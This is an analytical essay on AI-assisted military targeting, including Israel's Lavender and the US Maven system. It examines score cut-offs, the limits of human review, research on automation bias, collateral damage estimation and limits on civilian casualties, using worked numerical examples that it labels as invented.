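### What a cut-off implies about the cost of a mistake

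Anyone who sets a cut-off makes a judgement, perhaps without noticing it, about how bad a wrong strike is compared with how good a right one is. Let p be the probability that a marked person really is a fighter. Let V be the value of killing a fighter and C the cost of killing someone wrongly marked as one, both in the same units, and let holding fire count as zero. The expected value of a strike is then

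pV − (1 − p)C

This is positive only when

p > C ÷ (C + V)

A commander who requires a probability of at least 0.9 is therefore acting as if C were nine times V, so that one mistaken killing cancels out the benefit of nine correct ones. A requirement of 0.5 implies a ratio of 1 to 1, and 0.99 implies 99 to 1.

There is no evidence that Israeli officers did this calculation, and the law of war sets no such exchange rate. The formula ignores bystanders, who may die whether or not the target is a fighter, and counting them would raise the required probability. It also gives no value to holding fire, although another hour might let an analyst establish whether the target is a fighter. And it needs p to be a real probability, which a Lavender score may not be. Still, the formula helps in examining the assumptions behind a given cut-off.

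### Average and marginal precision

The 90 percent from the sample is an average over the whole list, including people whose scores were far above the cut-off. The choice of cut-off concerns only the people at the bottom of the list, who would drop off if the cut-off rose a little. The share of those people who are correctly marked, called the marginal precision, is usually lower than the average. The formula uses marginal precision, so putting 90 percent into it would not show that the army weighed a wrong strike at nine times a right one.

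In the following invented example, a list of 30,000 people falls into three equal bands by score.

| Score band | People | Precision | Wrong marks | Implied ratio of C to V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 10,000 | 0.97 | 300 | 32 to 1 |
| Middle | 10,000 | 0.90 | 1,000 | 9 to 1 |
| Lowest | 10,000 | 0.83 | 1,700 | 4.9 to 1 |
| Whole list | 30,000 | 0.90 | 3,000 | |

A random sample of this list would show a precision of about 90 percent, or 9 correct marks for each wrong one. But a commander who includes the lowest band is accepting only about 4.9 correct marks for each wrong one in that band (0.83 ÷ 0.17). A commander who believed in a ratio of 9 to 1 would stop at the end of the middle band. That would leave 20,000 people on the list, with an average precision of 93.5 percent, and remove more than half of the wrong marks.

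The average also falls slowly as the cut-off drops. Adding a fourth band of 10,000 people with a precision of 0.70 lowers the average for the whole list only from 90 percent to 85, while the implied ratio for the people added falls to 2.3 to 1.

B. described days without targets, when the officers had finished their targets very quickly and then lowered the cut-off. If the people with the highest scores were already dead or out of reach, the next day's strikes would fall entirely on people the lower cut-off had just added. In the example, 17 or 30 percent of that day's targets would be mistaken, although the officers could still point to a test showing 10 percent. RUSI warns that a low enough threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate, and a single average error rate would be slow to reveal this.

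The army could have looked for this by sampling each band separately, but splitting several hundred checks among the bands would have left too few in each for a precise estimate. With 100 checks in the lowest band, a result of 83 percent has a margin of error of about 7.4 points, so the true precision could be anywhere from about 76 to 90 percent, an implied ratio of roughly 3 to 1 to 9 to 1. Cutting the margin to two points would take nearly 1,400 checks in that band alone, and staff would have to test a new band whenever officers lowered the cut-off again.

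## What a human reviewer can catch in the time allowed

Sampling a list shows roughly how many mistakes it contains, but human reviewers, who act as a second filter after the software, still have to find them one by one.

Let e be the share of nominations that are wrong, and d the share of those wrong nominations that the reviewer catches. The errors that get through, as a share of the original list, are

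e(1 − d)

If 100 names on a list of 1,000 are wrong and the reviewer catches half of them, 50 get through, or 5 percent of the original list. A reviewer who catches 90 of them lets 10 through, and one who approves every name lets all 100 through.

A reviewer can also catch mistakes by rejecting a lot of names. Rejecting half of this list at random would catch about 50 of the errors, but it would also discard about 450 correct names, and 10 percent of the remaining names would still be wrong. To improve a list's precision, a reviewer must be able to tell wrong names from correct ones.

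### What the catch rate depends on

Marijan argues in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that people need training, time, authority and institutional support to evaluate AI recommendations instead of simply approving them. They also need independent information. An analyst who spends an hour on the same phone records that the software used may well repeat its mistake. An informant's report or a recent photograph could contradict the software, but it takes time to find one and training to know what to look for.

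A reviewer who notices a mistake also needs to be free to refuse. If superiors treat each rejection as a lost target, the reviewer may approve the strike anyway.

The time a reviewer needs also depends on the question. Recognizing a truck on a screen may take seconds, but finding out whose it is takes longer, and a picture of a man may not be enough to tell whether he belongs to an armed group.

### The 20-second check in Gaza

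According to Abraham's sources, once the Israeli army had approved Lavender's lists based on a sample, officers only had to confirm that a supposed junior militant was male before estimating bystander deaths. The armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said it did not take long to tell a male voice from a female one.

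The voice was independent evidence only of whether the target was male. A reviewer could therefore catch a woman using a phone that had belonged to her militant husband. But d was zero for wrongly marked men, because the check could not catch the militant's son or brother using the same phone, a policeman, or a man who shared a militant's name.

For the list as a whole, d was therefore the share of wrongly marked people who were women. If 20 of the 100 wrong names in the earlier example belonged to women, the check would remove those 20 and leave 80 men, so d would be 0.2. Nobody has published the real share. It may have been small, since a program that learns from the records of male militants will probably mark mostly men.

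The IDF denies that review worked like this and says an analyst must independently examine every target. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also considers the reports of decisions made in seconds probably incorrect, citing The Washington Post. But the Post's sources only partly support this view, since one said that at certain times the target only had to be male. The check may have varied between units and from week to week.

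At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours, and at an hour each, they take 37,000 hours. The table shows how long each workload would take 100 reviewers working ten hours a day.

| Time per name | Total hours | Days for 100 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 0.2 |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 | 3.1 |
| 1 hour | 37,000 | 37 |

Spending an hour on each name would have slowed the campaign a great deal, and some of the intelligence would have gone out of date in the meantime. Spending five minutes on each would have delayed it by three days. In five minutes, a reviewer might have noticed that a phone had changed hands, if the evidence was already on file.

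The workload also probably did not force officers to limit each check to 20 seconds. B. said he did dozens of these checks a day, and even 90 would take only half an hour at that speed. He had other duties, but he said the checks were short because officers had found that the system was right most of the time.

### How fast Maven's users work

The published figures for Maven are a mixture of operational counts, claims about capacity and one goal.

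In 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find possible targets for Ukrainian forces. It sent them 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day, Kraus reports. In Iran, US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day and had struck about 6,000 by the tenth, Manson recalled in her interview with Bateman.

GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. These figures probably come from an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who, according to Manson's book as cited by CSIS, said that language models made targeting five times faster.

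The figure of 1,000 decisions an hour is a goal that comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study based on interviews and a visit to an exercise in June 2023. Probasco wrote that army leaders hoped firing units would one day make that many "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. The Army Times article *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets per hour* also describes the figure as a goal.

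Vision of Humanity, a website run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, converts the goal to one decision every 3.6 seconds and says Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, has "seemingly confirmed" that the military reached it. His statement does not support that. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds, and that humans will always make the final decision to shoot. He gave no hourly rate and did not say which processes he meant.

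| Figure | Type of figure | Seconds per target |
|---|---|---|
| 70 in a day, Ukraine | Targets passed on | 1,234 |
| 267 in a day, Ukraine | Targets passed on (record) | 324 |
| 6,000 in ten days, Iran | Targets struck | 144 |
| 1,000 in a day, Iran | Targets struck | 86 |
| 5,000 a day | Claimed capacity | 17 |
| 1,000 an hour | Goal | 3.6 |

The last column shows the average gap between one target and the next. A person may spend longer than that on each target, because many people can review targets at once and, in Iran, staff may have chosen some targets before the war. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour equally, they would each have 72 seconds per decision. To give every target an hour of review at that rate, the army would need 1,000 people reviewing at the same time. At 5,000 targets a day, it would need 625 people, each working eight hours a day.

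The exercise comparison of 20 people using Maven with a cell of more than 2,000 also comes from Probasco. Kahn and colleagues describe it as a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but the hundredfold difference is in the number of staff. Army Times reports a large time saving from a different measure. In the first exercise, in late 2020, soldiers took 743 minutes to pass the location of an inflatable tank to a Marine missile unit, and a general said the same step later took less than one minute. These figures measure how quickly data moved between units and don't show how long anyone considered the target.

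Faster software could in principle leave people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said in remarks quoted by CSIS that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If the same staff handled ten times as many targets, each target would get 10 percent of the time it used to. Even then, if software did most of the collecting, analysis of each target could get more than the original 3 percent.

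But CSIS describes the fivefold gain from language models as coming on top of an earlier tenfold gain. Together they make the process 50 times faster, so the same staff would have 2 percent of the old time for each target. Even if collecting data took no time, analysts would have less time to examine each target than before. Cukor's percentages were surely rough, but they show that there is a limit to how much faster the process can get just by saving time on data collection.

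One artillery targeter's experience suggests that some users are already close to that limit. GZERO Media reports that he was sceptical of Maven at first but came to click "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. Accepting a detection does not approve a strike, and if the pictures clearly showed tanks, he may have been right each time. But later reviewers may assume he looked more closely than he did. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven has made targeting more accurate or reduced harm.

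### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It lowers d in our formula because a reviewer who would have caught a mistake when working alone lets it through when the machine's output contradicts their judgment.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested this in two simulations of drone warfare. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could keep or change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that a mistake could kill children.

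| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. It also didn't need to look human to persuade them. In the second experiment, a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box changed people's answers 65 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for a humanoid. Participants in that experiment wrongly rated the robot as better at the task than they were, and given that belief, it was reasonable to defer to it.

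These percentages don't predict how often a trained analyst would defer to the AI. Holbrook and colleagues say their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures, and they did not test soldiers. Participants relied on their memory of images they had seen briefly, whereas an analyst can often look at a picture again or ask a colleague. The uncertainty is similar, though. Nobody told participants whether their earlier answers had been right, and people who approve strikes may not find out either.

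Horowitz and Kahn used an easier task in a 2024 study of 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide, from the shape of its wings and tail, whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. People were more likely to change their answers when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. Automation bias also varied with people's experience of AI, in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

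Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of all trials where it gave advice, and the survey group did so in 9.0 percent. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

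The automation bias figures, 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, leave out cases where someone misidentifies an aircraft and the AI then makes the same mistake. That person has no reason to switch, so the error gets through, and the cadets' 8 percent doesn't mean they caught the other 92 percent of the AI's errors. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent, barely better than guessing. If their first answers in the easier rounds were about as good, cadets would have ended up with the right answer in roughly 69 percent of the trials with wrong advice (77 minus 8), and the public in 34 percent (52 minus 18).

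Those are rough values of d, and probably too high, because the practice rounds had no time limit and showed the whole aircraft. At those rates, reviewers given a list with 10 percent errors would let through errors equal to 3.1 and 6.6 percent of the list. Better aircraft recognition accounted for 25 points of the cadets' advantage, and resisting bad advice for 10. Training reviewers to identify targets may therefore help more than warning them about automation bias.

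Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove military education caused the difference. Three years passed between the two surveys, during which AI chatbots became common, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The cadets did pay attention to how well tested the adviser was, changing their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when it was well tested and 4.6 percent when it was not. The young people in the public sample hardly distinguished between the two.

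*Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of military ethics, found that no participant who received advice from a robot reported following it blindly. Several said they did not trust a computer's morals, and one called the robot "useful for intel" but did "not particularly trust it for advice". This is only somewhat reassuring, because people who doubt a machine's ethics may still trust it on who is a militant, which is the question a target reviewer faces.

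All of these tasks leave out the pressures of a real targeting cell, where a reviewer may be exhausted, grieving or under orders to produce more targets. In the robot and aircraft experiments, the machine was also wrong about half the time, far more often than any system anyone would deploy. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. More accurate software can therefore make reviewers worse at catching its errors. If e falls from 10 to 5 percent but d falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the errors that reviewers miss still make up 4 percent of the list.

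Asking reviewers to make their own judgement before they see the machine's might help. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring time to deliberate, because a similar measure reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But in their own experiments, participants committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most of those it contradicted still deferred to it.

Review can fail for reasons unrelated to bias. Kahn and colleagues point out that a military can order its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. If Abraham's sources are right, this happened with Lavender. Even an officer with excellent judgement would have caught only the mistaken targets who were women, because he was required to check only that the target was male.

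### Who should get the scarce time

The officer who argued that only senior commanders were worth an analyst's time explained to Abraham, "In war, there is no time to incriminate every target."

He is right that reviewers should not spend the same time on every target. But an hour of review prevents more mistaken strikes when it is spent on the kinds of targets where mistakes are most common, and senior commanders are unlikely to be among them. Israel probably knew much less about junior militants, whom it had not routinely tracked.

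Suppose 2 percent of senior nominations and 10 percent of junior ones are wrong, and spending an hour on each nomination catches half of the mistakes. A hundred hours of review would then prevent one mistaken strike if spent on senior targets and five if spent on junior ones. The officer's rule would save more lives only if a mistaken strike on a senior target killed more than five times as many people as one on a junior target. That is possible, because commanders may allow more bystander deaths for a senior target, but he did not make that argument.

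For the same reason, review prevents more mistakes when it focuses on the people with the lowest scores. In the earlier example of a list split into three bands, 17 percent of the people in the lowest band were wrongly listed, compared with 3 percent in the highest. At the same catch rate, a hundred hours of review would prevent eight or nine mistaken strikes in the lowest band and one or two in the highest. A military could therefore catch many of the mistakes in less time than a full examination of every name would take.

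The officer also assumed that the army had to attack everyone on the list, but it could have left a name alone until someone had time to check it. A real militant may kill soldiers or civilians in the meantime. But according to the sources, the army was bombing these men at home, usually at night, and not while they were fighting, so it had more time than an air defence crew with seconds to decide whether an aircraft is attacking. Another source called junior militants "garbage targets" because they mattered so little to the fighting, and if that is right, the army would have lost little by waiting.

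## Collateral damage estimates and limits on civilian deaths

A strike on a correctly identified militant may still endanger family members in the next room. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2015) describes the US method for estimating that danger.

The analyst first confirms that someone has positively identified the target, then draws a boundary around it at a distance called the collateral effects radius, which allows for the weapon's blast and fragments and for errors in aiming. If no civilian building or gathering place lies inside the boundary, the estimate is "low" and the analysis usually ends there. If one does, the estimate is "high" and the analyst goes on to the next of five levels, where limiting the choice of weapons usually gives a smaller radius.

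| Level | What the analyst examines | Main restriction if the estimate is low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One radius for almost any conventional weapon | None |
| 2 | A radius for guided weapons in general | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | A particular warhead, fuse and means of delivery | That warhead or, for guided weapons, one with a smaller radius |
| 4 | How well nearby types of building resist blast | Bombs must usually explode underground or inside the target |
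| 5 | How many civilians the strike is likely to hurt | Sometimes daytime or night-time only |

A strike with a low estimate can still hurt civilians. At the first three levels, the radius ends where a person standing in the open has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. Level 4 uses damage to buildings instead, because the Joint Chiefs assume that civilians will be indoors and that collapsing walls and debris will cause most of the harm. Only Level 5 estimates the number of casualties, so a strike that clears an earlier level has no casualty forecast.

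When time is short, aircrew or observers on the ground can make a quicker estimate, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded form of the method and warn that it can increase the risk.

### Counting people by the time of day

At Level 5, the analyst calculates a figure for each civilian building within reach of the weapon:

casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

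The number of people per 1,000 square feet comes from a table that each regional command fills in for houses, schools, hospitals and other kinds of building. The table has separate columns for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. If staff have a better count, such as one from watching who comes and goes, they use that instead. For people indoors, the casualty factor is 1 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if the building reaches only the outer half.

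The following example uses invented figures for a house close to the target and a school further away.

| | Affected area (sq ft) | Casualty factor | People per 1,000 sq ft, day | People per 1,000 sq ft, night | Casualties, day | Casualties, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| School | 4,000 | 0.25 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | 22 | 6 |

If the limit on expected casualties is 10, the target counts as "5 Low", but only for an attack at night. If the limit is 5, the target is "5 High" at any hour, and the strike needs approval from the defense secretary or the president unless they have delegated the decision. Raising the limit to 25 makes the estimate low even in the middle of the school day, although the pupils are no safer.

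The Joint Chiefs tell staff never to present a collateral damage estimate as a precise casualty count. Their definition of a casualty includes the injured, although public discussion usually treats limits on civilian casualties as limits on deaths.

### What the method leaves out

The method assumes that weapons work as designed, so it doesn't account for guidance failures. It doesn't count people whose presence staff cannot predict, such as pedestrians and passengers in passing cars. It also leaves out secondary explosions of munitions or fuel at the target, because the Joint Chiefs consider them impossible to predict consistently. The weapons data assume rolling ground and soft soil, but the dangerous area can be much larger on flat, open ground.

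These rules don't require an estimate for tank cannon, machine guns or most guns fired from aircraft, though the law of war still applies to them. The Joint Chiefs reason that the danger from such weapons comes mainly from where the rounds land, not from the explosive effect of each one.

Some of the method's other assumptions raise the forecast. The Joint Chiefs round each radius up, base the population tables on maximum densities, and describe the result as conservative. That description may be fair when a bomb works as intended and hits an ordinary building at a quiet hour. It is harder to defend for a busy street or an ammunition store, where the deaths left out of the forecast could outnumber those included.

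Estimates also go out of date. The 2009 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* required images no more than 90 days old, or 180 if nothing suggested that the area had changed. The 2015 edition requires the analyst to warn the commander of the extra risk if the images are older than 90 days. Even a 90-day-old image may show a neighbourhood before thousands of displaced people arrived.

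### The non-combatant casualty value

The limit in the school example is the non-combatant casualty value. A strike expected to exceed it requires higher approval but is not forbidden. The value is set out in the rules of engagement for each operation and has varied widely between operations.

The limit on expected civilian deaths determines which strikes need higher approval, while the legal test of proportionality also depends on the military advantage of the particular attack. If the limit is 10, a strike expected to kill two civilians in order to destroy one rifle would need no higher approval, but it would almost certainly be disproportionate. A strike expected to kill 12 civilians in order to stop a missile attack on a city would go to a higher authority and might well be lawful. The Joint Chiefs ask commanders to consider both the limit and proportionality, but staff at a busy headquarters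 can check a number against a limit much faster than they can weigh lives against military advantage.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the limit for a strike on Saddam Hussein was 30 expected civilian deaths, at which point planners had to ask President George W. Bush or Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld for permission. Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing* quotes a 2007 interview in which Marc Garlasco, a former US defence intelligence analyst, said that a strike expected to kill up to 29 people was "not a problem". The article also cites a book by journalist Andrew Cockburn, who reports that officials almost always approved such strikes on important targets. If so, the rule prevented few deaths, though it did establish who was responsible for them.

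Deptula recalled that the limit was zero for some targets in the fight against Islamic State. A former official quoted in BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* described tiers in which a higher forecast of civilian deaths needed a more senior commander's approval. BuzzFeed News found no clear-cut method for setting the limits, which often rested on military staff's subjective judgement. The Pentagon replied that its practices included all feasible measures to reduce civilian casualties. According to Defense Daily, General Lloyd Austin was known for giving flexibility to commanders who wanted to carry out a strike that their limit did not allow.

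The US military removed the value from its doctrine in 2018, Defense Daily reports. The Pentagon says its estimation process is rigorous and regularly updated with data from weapons and strikes. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, argues that the value was needed because it forced the military to discuss how many civilian casualties were acceptable. She has a point, since officers with a better forecast still need to know when to consult a superior. But a value can also encourage officers to treat every death below it as already approved.

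### Limits reported for Gaza

Abraham's sources said that early in the war the Israeli army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant Lavender had marked. For a senior commander the number could exceed 100. Nordot gives the example of an apartment block that the military flattened on 31 October 2023. (The figure of 15 for each high-level operative, which Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, conflicts with this account.)

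In December 2024, The New York Times described an order with a similar limit. According to a Reuters summary carried by Nukta, immediately after the Hamas-led attack the military authorised mid-ranking officers to strike a wide range of targets, even if a strike risked killing up to 20 civilians. Officers could now order attacks on rank-and-file militants at home among relatives and neighbours, not only when the men were alone outside. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the report, in earlier wars with Hamas the air force could strike only if it knew there would be no civilian casualties.

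According to GDN Online, the Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to select targets. Some of them may also have spoken to Abraham, but the Times had many more sources than his six officers, which makes a limit of about 20 civilian deaths much more credible.

According to Common Dreams, the newspaper also found that officers could risk more than 100 civilian deaths in some strikes on senior Hamas leaders, and that an order of 8 October allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Twenty-five strikes at the full allowance of 20 would have reached that total. The air force hit about 1,500 targets in the first 48 hours, so either the average forecast was below one civilian per target or the military did not enforce the daily limit.

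The IDF told the Guardian that it assesses each target individually and does not carry out a strike if the expected harm would be excessive. Individual assessment is compatible with a general limit, since American staff also estimate the harm for each target separately and then compare it with a value set in advance. But the IDF's statement contradicts the officers' claim that a militant's rank alone determined how many civilian deaths were acceptable in killing him.

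A limit of 20 is lower than Garlasco's 30, but the American limit applied to a head of state. In Gaza, by these accounts, a mid-ranking officer could risk 20 civilian lives to kill someone whom one of Abraham's sources called a "garbage target". Such a limit could be lawful only as a ceiling, if officers refused many strikes below it because the target was not important enough to justify the expected civilian deaths.

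Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* says the Times drew on Airwars' records of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. Airwars, a London-based group that monitors civilian harm, could not see the military's forecasts of civilian deaths, so its records do not show whether officers expected and accepted these deaths or had badly underestimated how many people were inside.

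### Estimating who was at home

According to Abraham's sources, software estimated how many people were in each house. It started with the number who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of residents thought to have left the neighbourhood. If half had left, the software counted five people in a house where ten had lived. The sources said the army did not watch each house to check, as it had in earlier operations, and one recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it. The Times likewise reported that the military assessed the risk with what Reuters called a "crude statistical model".

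This calculation can be correct for a neighbourhood and wrong for almost every building in it. Suppose 100 buildings normally house 24 people each, but 50 are now empty and the other 50 still hold 24. The software counts 12 people in each building, which gives the right total of 1,200. If the limit is 20, all 100 buildings pass, although a strike on any occupied one would put 24 people at risk.

"Where's Daddy?" directed officers to homes that someone had just entered, which were more likely than average to be occupied. An average that includes empty buildings would therefore tend to underestimate the number of people in the buildings the air force bombed.

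The IDF told the Guardian that it uses various methods and intelligence sources to make its assessments as accurate as possible. That may be true of some strikes, especially those on senior commanders, but the statement doesn't rule out a quick calculation for the rest.

Sometimes the militant had left by the time the bomb fell. One of Abraham's sources said this had happened many times, and that these strikes killed families for no reason. Officers did not always check again that the man was still there. Such a strike had no chance of killing him, even if Lavender had identified him correctly and the software had counted his family correctly.

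### The Hawija strike

On the night of 2–3 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, as part of the US-led coalition. The building was correctly identified, but the strike killed at least 70 civilians, according to the Netherlands Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026), a letter to the Dutch parliament. The peace organisation PAX, which did research in the town, counts at least 85 in *Committee Sorgdrager*.

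The factory reportedly held more than 18,000 kilograms of explosives. The Intercept (2022) reports that secondary explosions killed scores of people and damaged or destroyed thousands of homes. In an email included in the military's assessment, the chief of targets at US Central Command insisted that the collateral damage estimate had followed procedure and that his staff had spent hours on it.

He may have been right. The edition of the American method that came out six months later excludes secondary explosions, such as those from a weapons cache, and only instructs commanders to remain aware of the additional risk. If the edition in force in June had the same exclusion, staff could have followed every step and still left out the explosion that did most of the damage. Spending longer on the same worksheet would not have helped unless someone also asked how much explosive was in the factory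 and what would happen to the surrounding town if it all went off.

An independent Dutch commission led by the former minister Winnie Sorgdrager reported on the Hawija airstrike in January 2025. Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* says the commission found systematic errors that contributed to the deaths, and highlights its lessons about intelligence. In a later addendum, the commission reaffirmed that Dutch intelligence for the campaign had been structurally inadequate. A country without adequate intelligence of its own is badly placed to challenge an ally's estimate.

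The commission also found that Jeanine Hennis, the defence minister at the time of the strike, had misled parliament by telling it that the pilot could have aborted the mission if worried about the risks. According to the commission, the pilot had no say (DutchNews.nl, *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija*, 2025).

Forecasts can improve only if someone compares them with the results. The commission concluded that the Dutch detachment commander should have mentioned suspected civilian casualties in his mission report. It also found that a video compilation shown to the minister and senior officials on 9 June 2015 must have made clear that civilian deaths were extremely likely.

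The Dutch cabinet has apologised but maintains that the strike was lawful. Proportionality depends on the harm an attacker expected, so a high death toll does not by itself prove a violation. But a foreseeable explosion remains legally relevant even if the attacker's form has no place to record it.

### How a misidentified person disappears from the forecast

At Hawija, the staff had the right target but underestimated the danger around it. If a civilian is mistakenly chosen as the target, the collateral damage estimate doesn't count that person as a civilian death. Even a limit of zero expected civilian deaths would allow a strike on a shopkeeper alone on an empty road if software had marked him as a militant because he uses a militant's old phone.

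The omission can be much larger when the target is a building. If staff wrongly record a house with 12 people inside as a barracks, the estimate includes none of them, because the American method doesn't count people in a purely military target as civilian casualties. If staff instead record the house as having both a military and a civilian use, the method treats everyone in it as a civilian unless there is more specific intelligence. The estimate then includes up to 12 of them, depending on how much of the house the weapon affects.

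US Central Command made its collateral damage estimate seven weeks before another coalition strike, which the Dutch defence ministry investigated. The intelligence described a building that housed Islamic State members and their families. By the time of the strike, the members appeared to have gone, and two other families were moving out to escape nearby bombing, Just Security reports. Nobody in the building survived. American analysts don't have to warn that their images are old until 90 days have passed, but the description of this building became wrong within seven weeks.

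The Joint Chiefs' method requires identification while staff are developing a target and again before the attack, and an unidentified target cannot proceed. The damage analyst only has to confirm that someone else has made the identification. This division of work is reasonable, since an expert on blast may know nothing about phone records. But the analyst receives the same yes whether the identification was 70 percent or 99 percent likely to be right, and the casualty forecast does not account for the uncertainty.

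A footnote in the 2015 instruction says that, according to operational feedback, "most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification". The Joint Chiefs give no figures, and most incidents may not mean most deaths. Still, the casualty estimate assumes that the target has been identified correctly, so it leaves out what is, by their account, the most common cause of civilian harm.

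## How error, review and collateral limits combine

How much harm a recommender's mistakes cause depends on how many of them reviewers catch and how many bystanders each strike kills. A simple model illustrates how these factors combine. Its numbers are invented because no military has published the required figures.

Let N be the number of nominations. As before, e is the share that are wrong and d the share of those mistakes that reviewers catch. Each strike kills b bystanders on average. Suppose also that reviewers never reject a correct target, that every approved strike kills its target, and that everyone wrongly marked is a civilian. The number of civilian deaths is then

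Ne(1 − d)(1 + b) + N(1 − e)b

The first part of the formula covers mistaken strikes, each of which kills the misidentified person and b bystanders. The second part covers strikes on real fighters, each of which kills b bystanders.

### Changing one setting at a time

Suppose 10 percent of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and reviewers catch 20 of the 100 mistakes. The strikes then kill 80 misidentified civilians along with 900 fighters. If each of the 980 strikes also kills three bystanders, another 2,940 civilians die, bringing the civilian total to 3,020.

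| Setting changed | Strikes | Misidentified people | Bystander deaths | All civilian deaths | Fighters killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (e = 0.10, d = 0.2, b = 3) | 980 | 80 | 2,940 | 3,020 | 900 |
| b = 1.5 | 980 | 80 | 1,470 | 1,550 | 900 |
| b = 0 | 980 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 900 |
| d = 1 (reviewers catch every mistake) | 900 | 0 | 2,700 | 2,700 | 900 |
| e = 0 (software makes no mistakes) | 1,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |

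Halving the bystander deaths per strike saves 1,470 civilians, but eliminating the software's errors saves only 20. The software still nominates 1,000 people, so fighters replace the 100 people it used to mark wrongly, and strikes on those fighters also kill bystanders. Perfect review saves 320 civilians because it cancels the 80 mistaken strikes without replacing them.

A generous bystander limit can therefore make the error rate look unimportant. An official could truthfully say that better software would hardly have changed the death toll, even though 80 people died because someone took them for fighters. With no bystander deaths, those 80 people are the entire civilian toll. In this example, mistaken strikes kill more civilians than correct ones once b falls below about 0.1, or one bystander death for every ten strikes.

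American practice in Afghanistan was near the strict end of this range. McNeal's *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation* reports that the president or the defense secretary had to approve any preplanned strike expected to cause even one civilian casualty. McNeal found that fewer than 1 percent of preplanned US operations that followed the estimation process caused collateral damage. Failure to identify the target caused 70 percent of these incidents, weapon malfunctions caused 22 percent, and deliberate decisions to accept the harm caused 8 percent. These are shares of incidents, not deaths, but they fit the model's prediction that most of the harm remaining under a strict limit comes from mistakes.

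### Why a limit per strike does not cap the total

Both parts of the formula are multiplied by N. With the original settings, 100 nominations lead to 302 civilian deaths and 1,000 lead to 3,020, even if every strike stays within the same limit. A military that halved b to 1.5 but doubled its nominations from 1,000 to 2,000 would kill 3,100 civilians, 80 more than before.

The proportionality rule applies to each attack separately, so it does not limit the total harm across attacks. Sari's *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* describes it as an absolute ceiling on the incidental civilian harm that an attack may be expected to cause. A research proposal reproduced by Trea calls the failure to count cumulative harm a "critical blindspot" and suggests a further test, "strategic proportionality", which would weigh the total harm against a side's strategic objectives. This test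 would be hard to apply, because a government with an ambitious enough objective could use it to justify almost any total.

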